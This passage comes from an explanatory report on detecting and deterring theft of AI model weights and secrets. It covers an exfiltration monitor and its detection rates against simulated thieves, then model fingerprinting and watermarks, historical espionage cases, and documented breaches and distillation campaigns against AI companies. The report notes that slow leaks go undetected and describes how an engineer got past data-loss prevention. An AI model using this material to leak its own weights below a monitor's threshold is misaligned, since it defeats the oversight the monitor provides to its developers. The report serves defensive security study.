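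A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at $200 and end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The researchers set *α* to 0.005, so the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 200.

Suppose *q* is 10% and *λ* is 2. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If an honest server produces mismatches in exactly 10% of answers, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. Suppose instead that a compromised server produces a mismatch in every second answer, starting with the first. The evidence starts at 1, is 2.8, 2.2, 6.3, 5.0 and 14.0 after each of the first five answers, and passes 200 at the 13th.

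A slower leak takes much longer to detect. If the theft raises the share of answers with a mismatch from 10% to only 15%, the monitor needs roughly 430 answers to reach 200, even with the best fixed value of *λ*.

The actual monitor tracks seven kinds of mismatch, grouped by the size of the expected token's lead. It averages the evidence from all seven and adjusts *λ* as answers come in. Errors in estimating the honest rates add at most another 0.5% to the chance of a false alarm, so the total is at most 1%.

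The experiments tested the monitor on four open models against two simulated thieves. Only the stronger thief knew the seed, and it leaked data more slowly, at three different rates. The table shows how often the monitor raised an alarm within 250 answers in simulated runs with the stronger thief. Leak rates are in bits per token.

| Model | Weaker thief: median answers before alarm | Stronger thief, slowest leak | Stronger thief, middle rate | Stronger thief, fastest leak |
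|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The monitor caught the weaker thief in every run on every model and raised no false alarms on honest answers. The researchers created the 1,000 runs for each setting by repeatedly drawing from the same 250 answers, so the results are less certain than those from 1,000 separate tests.

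Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method would class as dangerous. This rule gave a false alarm in almost every honest run and never caught the weaker thief. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this use of their classification, but the failure shows that detection depends heavily on the rule for combining flags.

The stronger thief usually went undetected on OLMoE-1B-7B and always did on Qwen3-30B-A3B. On an honest server, about 1.7% of these models' tokens differed from the replay, compared with about 0.5% for the other two models, so a theft was harder to detect. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of their network for each token. Rounding may change which parts they use and so affect the answer more. The researchers regard this as a hypothesis, since the four models also differ in other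 ways.

A large company could probably improve on these results because it has more data. The researchers estimated the honest rates from only 125 answers per model. With so few answers, their formula gives an upper estimate of 5.6% even for a mismatch that never occurred. With 12,500 answers the estimate would be about 0.06%, so a much smaller increase would stand out. But the company would have to collect those answers while it was sure that nobody had compromised the server. It might also have to repeat the work whenever the model, the equipment or the mix of questions changed.

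The leaks the monitor missed were slow. At 0.03 bits per token, the fastest rate tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens. A company that sends out 250 billion tokens a day would need almost three years to produce them, or about 107 days if the thief had compressed the weights tenfold. A one-kilobyte secret would take only about 530 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that holding leaks to such rates does not protect small secrets.

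### Scrambling the weights in memory

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) tries to prevent one kind of theft instead of detecting it. AI companies often rent computers in other companies' data centres, where someone with access to neighbouring machines or the wiring might be able to read the memory of the graphics processors that run a model. Weights normally sit in long, continuous stretches of that memory, which makes them easy to reassemble, so CloakLM scatters them. On two models, the share of memory ranges stored in one piece fell from over 90% to under 3%.

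The researchers rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes from raw memory in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in that time with it. They measured no slowdown in answers from models of up to 30 billion parameters, although models took longer to load. CloakLM works only if the server's software is secure, so it does not protect against the attackers in the detection experiments, who control that software.

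### What remains untested

None of these four papers reports a trial on the live traffic of a large AI service, where honest answers may vary more. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers branched at about 5% of positions, compared with 0.2% when they repeated the test with a Llama model on their own equipment. If a busy service varies as much as GPT-4o mini did, the verifier would have to accept more tokens, and more data could leak. The experiments also left out a technique that many services use to speed up their answers, in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check. Rinberg and colleagues expect some versions of it to weaken the bounds.

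The detection experiments also ended when the software raised an alarm. CISA's tests showed that staff may not act on a real alarm. None of the papers includes a staged theft of dummy weights from a company's real service, which would test the staff's response as well as the detector.

An insider with permission to copy weights may not need to send them through customers' answers, and one who manages the verifier or its records could undermine the assumptions behind the bounds. Anthropic's 2025 protections did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers. Physical theft also avoids every check on network traffic, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Brown and colleagues and Rinberg and colleagues both exclude physical theft from their analyses.

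The papers do not establish whether any AI company runs these detectors. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both detection papers, but neither describes a detector in use there. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing their scheme "in real-world settings", but they do not name the organisation or report any results.

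## Whether later use of stolen data reveals the theft

A thief who gets past every monitor inside a company may still reveal the theft later by using the stolen data. The likelihood depends on what the thief wants from the data, how many people have to know about it, and whether the data carries a mark its owner can recognise.

### Why a thief stays quiet

A victim who learns of a theft can replace passwords and keys, block the intruder's way in and plant false information. A government can also bring charges, impose sanctions or retaliate in kind. After Microsoft revoked its stolen signing key in 2023, Storm-0558 could no longer use it to forge working tokens.

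Suppose a spy can read a company's email. With restrained use, the spy learns one unit of useful information a month and has a 2% chance of being discovered each month, so the access lasts 50 months on average and yields 50 units. Bolder use brings three units a month but raises the monthly chance of discovery to 10%, so the access lasts ten months on average and yields 30 units. Bolder use yields more in total only if it multiplies the monthly gain by more than it multiplies the risk.

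This reasoning applies better to continuing access than to a single copied file. An owner can change a key to make the stolen one worthless, but cannot take back a design or a set of model weights. A thief who has finished copying a model therefore has less to lose from discovery. The thief still fears retaliation, and still wants the next model because stolen weights lose most of their commercial advantage within a year.

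### What makes secrecy hard to keep

Stolen data brings no benefit until somebody uses it, and others may notice that use. If a company suddenly matches a rival's results, people may ask how. Running a large model also takes engineers and computers, so more people learn of the theft. If each person who knows has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing it each year, the chance that it is exposed in a given year is about 2% with 20 people and 86% with 2,000.

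Real people do not behave so uniformly. Staff at an intelligence agency face prison for talking and may believe in the work, while engineers at a private company can move to a competitor. Past cases of secretly used information give some idea of how long such secrets last, although these too are only the cases that came to light.

### Reading German messages

From early 1940, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, building on Polish work, read many of the messages that German forces encrypted with the Enigma machine. Germany could have ended this by changing its machines or procedures, so the Allies limited how commanders used the intelligence, which they called Ultra.

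Commanders generally needed another plausible source before they could act on a decrypted message. In the Mediterranean, the British would send an aircraft near a supply convoy whose route they already knew. The crews saw the aircraft and could blame it for the attack that followed. Early in the war, the British also attributed decrypted information to an invented spy called Boniface.

These precautions sometimes failed. In June 1941, decrypted messages showed where German supply ships were waiting in the Atlantic. The Admiralty planned to spare two of them so that the losses would look less suspicious, but British warships came across both by chance and captured or sank them too. The German navy investigated and decided that Enigma was still secure. It reached the same conclusion in later inquiries, blaming spies, radar and radio direction finding.

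The British had good reason to fear discovery. In February 1942 the German navy, unaware that anyone had been reading its messages, added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic U-boats. The change shut Bletchley Park out of most of that traffic for about ten months.

Germany never established during the war that the Allies had broken Enigma. The public learned of it in 1974, 34 years after the British began reading the messages, when the government allowed a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, to publish *The Ultra Secret*. About 9,000 people worked for Bletchley Park at its peak. If each had a 0.1% chance of exposing the secret in a given year, that many people would be expected to produce nine exposures a year. One member of staff, John Cairncross, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union, but the Soviets had their own reasons to keep the secret.

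German codebreakers kept a similar secret for only a little over a year. From early 1942 they read much of the traffic in a cipher that the Allies used for Atlantic convoys. The British found out because they could read German Enigma messages, which showed that U-boat commanders were receiving information from the cipher, and they replaced it in June 1943.

### The atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British atomic programme, began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1941. From 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, where American and British scientists designed the bomb, and he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, used such reports to guide research, but most of his colleagues did not know the reports existed.

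The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days. The Central Intelligence Agency had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first test. Even such visible, unexplained progress did not prove espionage, because the Soviet Union had excellent physicists and the American government had published a long technical account of its project in 1945.

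The proof came from encrypted Soviet telegrams that the United States had been collecting since 1939. In 1943, army codebreakers began trying to read them in a project later named Venona. The Soviets used one-time pads, lists of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if nobody uses the same numbers twice. But in early 1942, the Soviet office that produced the pads printed thousands of duplicate pages. The codebreakers found messages encrypted with the same page and slowly recovered parts of the text. By September 1949, a telegram from 1944 had led investigators to Fuchs, who confessed the following January.

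He was discovered about eight years after his first disclosure. A defector exposed another spy much faster. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, left with secret documents in September 1945. The documents identified the British physicist Alan Nunn May, who had handed over uranium samples that summer.

Other atomic spies stayed hidden from the public much longer. By 1950, the Venona decrypts had led investigators to Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist, but the government did not want to reveal the decrypts in court and never charged him. The public learned of his role only after the government released the telegrams in 1995. Investigators had noticed the theft, but a count of thefts based on public information would have omitted it for more than four decades.

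### American hacking tools in Chinese hands

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had taken from the Equation Group, which outside researchers link to the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency. Two later investigations found that Chinese groups had versions of some of the tools before the Shadow Brokers released them.

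The security company Symantec reported in *Buckeye* (2019) that the Buckeye group, which has links to China, had used a variant of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor, against targets in Hong Kong and Belgium in March 2016. This was more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published DoublePulsar in April 2017. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely rebuilt the tool from network traffic captured during an American attack, which would mean that the NSA exposed the tool by using it. Symantec's report came three years after Buckeye's first known use of the tool.

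Check Point, another security company, described an older case in *The Story of Jian* (2021). It found that a Chinese group known as APT31 had copied an Equation Group exploit by 2014 and used the copy from at least 2015. The American defence company Lockheed Martin noticed the exploit in use and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in March 2017. Nobody publicly recognised the exploit as a copy until four years later, when Check Point compared it with the code the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

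Both discoveries therefore depended on a second theft, which the thieves made public. Without the Shadow Brokers' leak, outside investigators would have had no originals to compare with the Chinese versions. The NSA had the originals and may have recognised the copies earlier.

| Case | Secret use or theft began | Discovery | Delay | Cause of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma messages | 1940 | 1974, by the public | 34 years | British government allowed a book |
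| Allied convoy cipher | Early 1942 | By June 1943 | Just over a year | British read German messages |
| Klaus Fuchs | 1941 | 1949 | 8 years | Reused Soviet encryption pages |
| Alan Nunn May | 1945 | September 1945 | Months | A defector |
| DoublePulsar variant | By March 2016 | 2019, publicly | At least 3 years | Comparison with leaked tools |
| Jian | By 2014 | 2021, publicly | About 7 years | Comparison with leaked tools |

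Later use of stolen data contributed to several of these discoveries but seldom proved a theft. U-boats made suspiciously accurate attacks and the Soviet Union built a bomb earlier than forecast, but investigators still needed a message, a witness or an original to compare with the suspected copy. Discovery could take years even when thousands of people knew the secret. AI companies would probably find it harder than wartime agencies did to keep such a secret, because their staff change employers often.

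### Recognising a copied model

A stolen AI model is easier to identify than a stolen idea, because training gives each model billions of numbers that another developer would not reproduce by chance. An owner can measure those numbers, or the behaviour they produce, to test whether a suspect model derives from its own. This measurement is called a fingerprint. A watermark is a mark the owner adds deliberately.

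The simplest evidence of theft comes from the model's weights. A thief can reorder the weights or flip some of their signs without changing the model's answers, so a direct comparison with the original may fail. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to undo these changes. The method uses the numbers that represent each word fragment to work out how a thief might have rearranged the model, then compares the weights that determine how strongly each fragment influences the others.

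AWM separated 60 pairs of related models from 90 pairs of unrelated ones without error, even though some of the derived models had been trained on up to 5.5 trillion more tokens. In one test, 16 models derived from two versions of Llama 2 had similarity scores of at least 96.6%, while 16 independent models scored below 1%. A comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measure what happens inside a model as it reads. A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers called a hidden state. If *h* is the hidden state before a layer and *h*′ the one after it, the strength of that layer's change is

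*ρ* = ‖*h*′ − *h*‖ / ‖*h*‖,

where the double bars mean the length of the list, treated as an arrow in space. The fingerprint combines *ρ* with its change from the previous layer and the total distance moved since the start, for 200 test texts. Reordering the numbers does not alter these lengths, so that disguise has no effect.

The method correctly sorted all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs with a cut-off of 0.5. Six models that other developers had further trained from Llama-2-7b, on subjects such as finance and mathematics, kept similarity scores close to 1. The researchers report that the fingerprint survived attacks designed to evade it if the attacker did not know the test texts.

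The comparison with older methods shows that fingerprints can easily lead to false accusations of theft. REEF, which compares hidden states directly, classed all 672 unrelated pairs as related at the same cut-off. Part of the error was statistical. With 200 samples and 8,192 numbers per sample, REEF's similarity measure gave two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976, while a corrected version gave 0.001. Even after the correction, seven unrelated models had an average similarity of 0.69, probably because training on similar text leads models to represent it similarly.

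*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) argued that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's publicly released Qwen-2.5 14B, citing a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' weights. Huawei denied it. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later tested several fingerprints on more than 110 pairs of models. The method behind the Huawei claim gave overlapping scores to independent models and to models of different sizes from the same series, so a high score alone is weak evidence of copying. Outsiders could examine the claim only because both companies had published their models' weights.

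### When the owner can only ask questions

A thief who sells access to a stolen model would probably keep the weights private, so the owner would have to judge the model by its answers. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) send questions to the suspect model and calculate how likely the original model, and several unrelated models, would have been to write each token of the reply. If the suspect is a copy, the pattern of probabilities should look more like the original model's own pattern than like those of the unrelated models.

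This method was right in 82% to 96% of cases, depending on which of six source models the researchers were protecting. The suspect models included some with changed instructions, compressed weights or further training. Similarity fell after further training, and fell more after a merge with another model. Asking more questions improved detection; for Qwen3-8B, the method caught 69% of copies with three questions and 89% with 20, at a false-positive rate of 3%.

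That false-positive rate is a problem for an owner who tests many competitors. Suppose 50 models are on sale and one is a copy. The test would flag about 1.5 innocent models on average. If it catches 93% of copies, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the best-known reasoning model tested, a flagged model would have about a 39% chance of being the copy. Yang and colleagues recommend treating a match as supporting evidence, not as proof.

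A deliberate watermark can give a clearer answer. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) describes a common design in which the owner trains the model to give a set reply to a secret trigger prompt. The owner later sends the trigger to a suspect model and checks whether the reply begins as expected. In experiments for *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept such a watermark after further training on a dataset of general instructions and one of medical conversations. Training on trillions of new tokens would be a harsher test. A thief can also block unusual prompts before they reach the model.

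*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, 2025) tests whether a model was copied by using the order of the original model's training data. Models tend to memorise text from late in training better than text from early on. If the owner shuffled the data at random, an independently trained model should not favour the same late examples. A correlation with the owner's secret order is therefore evidence of copying, and the owner can calculate exactly how unlikely a correlation that strong would be by chance. The test should also distinguish a copied model from one trained on the same data in a different order.

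| Method | What the owner needs from the suspect | Result | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Its weights | No errors on 150 pairs | No errors, with up to 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Tang and colleagues | Its hidden states | No errors on 770 pairs | Scores near 1 on six models |
| Yang and colleagues | Its answers | 82% to 96% correct | Lower similarity |
| *Prompt2Fingerprint* | Its reply to a trigger | – | Most marks survived on two datasets |
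| Kuditipudi | Its answers, or text it wrote | Evidence of measurable strength | – |

The researchers tested mostly small open models, and a thief might try harder to hide a valuable one. *Stemma* (2026), which presents another question-based test, explicitly assumes that the suspect's operator has not adapted the model or its interface to evade detection.

### A model that outsiders never see

Of these tests, Zeng's needs the suspect model's weights, Tang's needs its hidden states, and the rest need answers or other text from it. A government that uses a stolen model to analyse intercepted messages inside its own buildings gives outsiders none of these. A company can also withhold them by using the model only to help its own researchers. Like the readers of the stolen-email portal that the FBI described, these users would leave no trace on the victim's network.

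If there is a 20% chance that a thief ever gives outsiders access to a stolen model, and a 90% chance that the owner would then test and recognise it, later use reveals only 18% of thefts. Nobody has measured the first probability, and it probably differs widely between thieves, because a criminal who wants money has to sell something, while an intelligence agency can benefit without giving outsiders access.

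Private use might still leak some text. If a state used a stolen model to write deceptive emails, the model's owner could try Kuditipudi's test on the text alone if it obtained enough of them. The owner would first have to suspect that its model wrote the emails, and would also have to rule out that a paying customer had used the model to write them.

Using a stolen training method leaves even less evidence. Two teams that use the same method produce models with different weights, so comparing their weights won't show that they share a method. The thief may also improve the method or combine it with others. A similar ability in a rival's model is weak evidence of theft, since it could also come from independent discovery or distillation.

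Independent discovery is common enough to make an accusation of theft hard to prove. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of public-key encryption in 1973. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published essentially the same system in 1977 without knowing of Cocks's work, which GCHQ kept secret until 1997. An outsider who saw both descriptions could easily have suspected a leak.

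Signs that a rival is using the same method are weaker evidence of theft than a fingerprint match between models. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival stole its method. A thief would show signs of the method within a year with 90% probability, and an honest rival working on the same problem would do so with 60% probability. Seeing those signs raises the owner's estimate from 10% to only 14%. If the owner instead suspects stolen weights and gets a match from a fingerprint that catches 93% of copies and wrongly flags 3% of other models, the estimate rises from 10% to about 77%.

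Later use of stolen training data or internal messages may reveal the theft, but only if a recognisable detail gets out. A model trained on the stolen data may repeat unusual passages from it, including any canary traps. A careless thief might reveal names or dates from the messages, but one who only reads them for ideas need not reveal any.

### Recording encrypted data to read later

Some thieves must wait years before they can use what they take. In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, someone copies encrypted data and keeps it until they can decrypt it. American codebreakers had to work this way in the Venona project, and they were still extracting text from wartime Soviet telegrams when it closed in 1980. Soviet intelligence learned of the project from its own spies in the 1940s, but it could not take back the telegrams the Americans had already collected.

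Modern internet connections usually encrypt data in two steps. The two computers first use public-key encryption to agree on a temporary secret key, then encrypt the data with that key. An eavesdropper who records the whole exchange cannot read it today. But if a future computer can break the public-key encryption, the eavesdropper can recover the temporary key from the recording and read the data.

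Segal (2026) explains in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key systems that most of the internet relies on. Experts have assumed that such machines may arrive within five to ten years. Post-quantum cryptography replaces RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with systems designed to resist quantum computers.

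An eavesdropper can record encrypted data at an internet provider or on a cable outside the company, and the owner has almost no chance of noticing. The company's logs show an ordinary transfer to the intended recipient. Nobody can use the stolen data until someone decrypts it, so later use cannot reveal the theft before then. The attack reaches only data that crosses a link the thief can tap. Weights that never leave one building are safe from it, but email and copies sent between data centres may not be.

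The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years an organisation needs to change its encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the current kind. If

*x* + *y* > *z*,

some of the data sent before the change will become readable while it still matters. Suppose *y* is three years and *z* is seven. A training method that needs one year of secrecy is safe, because 1 + 3 is less than 7. The identity of an informant who needs protection for 25 years is not. For data that someone has already recorded, *y* no longer matters, and the owner can only hope that *x* is smaller than *z*.

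Most AI data therefore looks less exposed than diplomatic or military secrets, as long as *z* remains large. A thief who recorded a transfer of model weights in 2026 and decrypted it in 2033 would have a model several generations old. Details about staff or a dangerous ability might keep some value, although freely available models might offer that ability by then.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) warned that *z* might be shorter than organisations had planned for. Leading AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries that affect the security of some current encryption systems. The agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. It did not identify those adversaries, describe a case or indicate how much they had collected, so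 the claim is an intelligence agency's assertion.

*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the NSA also did not name the companies or the vulnerable algorithms. Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The NSA may have been referring to this discovery, to others that remain secret, or to both.

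In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) identifies the two standards as ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on keys, and ML-DSA, which they use for digital signatures. The secrecy of recorded data depends only on ML-KEM, because forging a signature years later does not reveal the contents of an old message. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. The NSA and two other government bodies said the recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

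The practical advice is to change encryption sooner and to make it easy to change again. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for American federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and Google is aiming for 2029. A company that finishes the change in 2029 protects only what it sends afterward, because anything an eavesdropper recorded in 2026 is still under the old encryption.

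## Known thefts from AI companies, and what the companies say of their defences

Few thefts from leading AI companies are publicly known. The thieves took internal messages, design documents and the outputs of models already on sale, but no intruder is known to have copied a finished model out of a data centre. The cases differ widely in how soon the company noticed the theft and whether it told anyone.

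### Messages from OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The New York Times made the theft public in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. According to The Star's syndicated copy of the story, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models.

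OpenAI noticed the intrusion within a few months at most. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's copy of the story, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), reports that executives told employees at a company meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They believed the hacker was an individual with no ties to a foreign government, according to Verdict's *Hacker stole OpenAI’s internal AI details in 2023* (2024), and decided not to publicise the theft. Paganini's *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach* (2024) adds that the company did not notify the police, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

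The public learned of the OpenAI theft about 15 months after the staff did, and only because insiders talked to a newspaper. No published account explains how the hacker was discovered or how OpenAI ruled out a foreign government. A state-backed group would want to look like a lone hobbyist, and OpenAI reached its conclusion without a police investigation to check it.

Some people inside OpenAI were more worried. After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked there, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, but it denied that his security concerns were the reason and disputed his description of its defences.

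### Nineteen months of undetected theft at Google

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best documented case because prosecutors had to prove it in court. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, so he had permission to read much of what he took. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The stolen secrets covered Google's own AI chips, the machines built around them, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

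Google had a data-loss-prevention system that monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Automated tools and analysts also compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges, and an employee who seemed to be in two places at once would set off an alert. Ding copied text from the source files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. According to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, the Justice Department said in 2024 that this method had evaded the data-loss-prevention system.

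Ding also hid two other jobs from Google. Within a month of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and met investors there. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers. That November he circulated a Zhisuan document with the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's platform.

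A later, separate upload first drew Google's attention. On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google detected this within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the 1,000 files he had taken earlier.

Google discovered the earlier uploads three weeks later, when investigators searched Ding's network history after the company learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Camera footage from the entrance to his office building also showed a colleague scanning his badge on three days when Ding was in China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two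 weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he still had them after he signed the statement.

Google discovered the first upload about 19 months after it happened, and the last of the 1,000 files nearly eight months after it was uploaded. Google could reconstruct the theft because it had kept its records that long. If it had deleted them after 90 days, as many of Mandiant's clients do, a search in late December would have found the upload of 2 December but none of the earlier ones.

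A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria left the trade-secret convictions in place but threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government.

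On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

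Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If such a thief could stay hidden for 19 months, a trained spy with the same access could probably stay hidden at least as long. The case is weaker evidence that a theft of model weights would stay hidden, because weights are far larger than a few thousand pages of text.

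### A lawsuit and two breached suppliers

A company can also discover an insider's theft much sooner. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models in late July, days before he resigned, then renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. xAI said it found the copying within about three weeks, in a routine review of logs from its security software. The complaint gives only one side of the dispute. Ding's first uploads came more than a year and a half before he resigned, so a check on departing staff would have found them only if it looked back that far.

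AI companies also depend on their suppliers to notice when data the suppliers hold is stolen. In November 2025 an attacker copied a dataset from Mixpanel, an analytics firm. The dataset included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI customers. Mixpanel noticed the attack on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI told its customers soon afterwards and said the attacker had not entered its systems.

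A breach at Mercor, which pays experts to write training data for leading AI companies, came closer to the material that a rival would want. Suppliers such as Mercor hold some of this material outside the AI companies' own defences. In March 2026 Mercor confirmed that it was among the victims of an attack through LiteLLM, a popular open-source program into which hackers had inserted malicious code. An extortion group claimed to have Mercor's data.

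### Distillation through customer accounts

A distiller can open accounts, ask a model questions and train on the answers without breaking in, though the developers' terms of service forbid this. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic told two American senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had run a larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

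| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions | Request metadata, which led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
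| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure and a match with its product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Abilities close to those of Claude Mythos Preview | – |

Anthropic found these campaigns by comparing accounts with each other. The Alibaba campaign used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, and each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might have. Anthropic's example is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's campaign, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times.

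The distillers tried to prevent such comparisons by buying access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with those of unrelated customers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how distillers get a model to write out its hidden reasoning. It warns that distillation is hard to detect because people also use each of these methods for harmless purposes.

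Anthropic noticed at least two of the campaigns quickly. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic's letter about Alibaba's campaign is dated five days after the campaign ended.

OpenAI also said in early 2026 that Chinese companies had distilled its models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Just Security, a law and policy website, reports that Google had documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, and that as early as 2024 Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's service.

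In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies: the four Anthropic had accused, plus StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies dated the campaigns to at least late 2024 and considered distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They accused Moonshot of using 18 American models to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies also argued that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

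These accusations come from competitors and a rival government. Anthropic already supported limits on chip exports to China and uses the accusations to argue for them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the advisory's allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Still, several organisations with separate records describe the same behaviour, and Anthropic's counts come from its own servers.

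American developers could detect distillation because the distiller had to use their service. Every question left a record of the account, the payment, the network address and the text. Private use of stolen weights leaves no such records, so catching distillers is poor evidence that a company would notice a theft of weights. No one knows what share of distillation the companies detect.

### No known theft of a leading closed model

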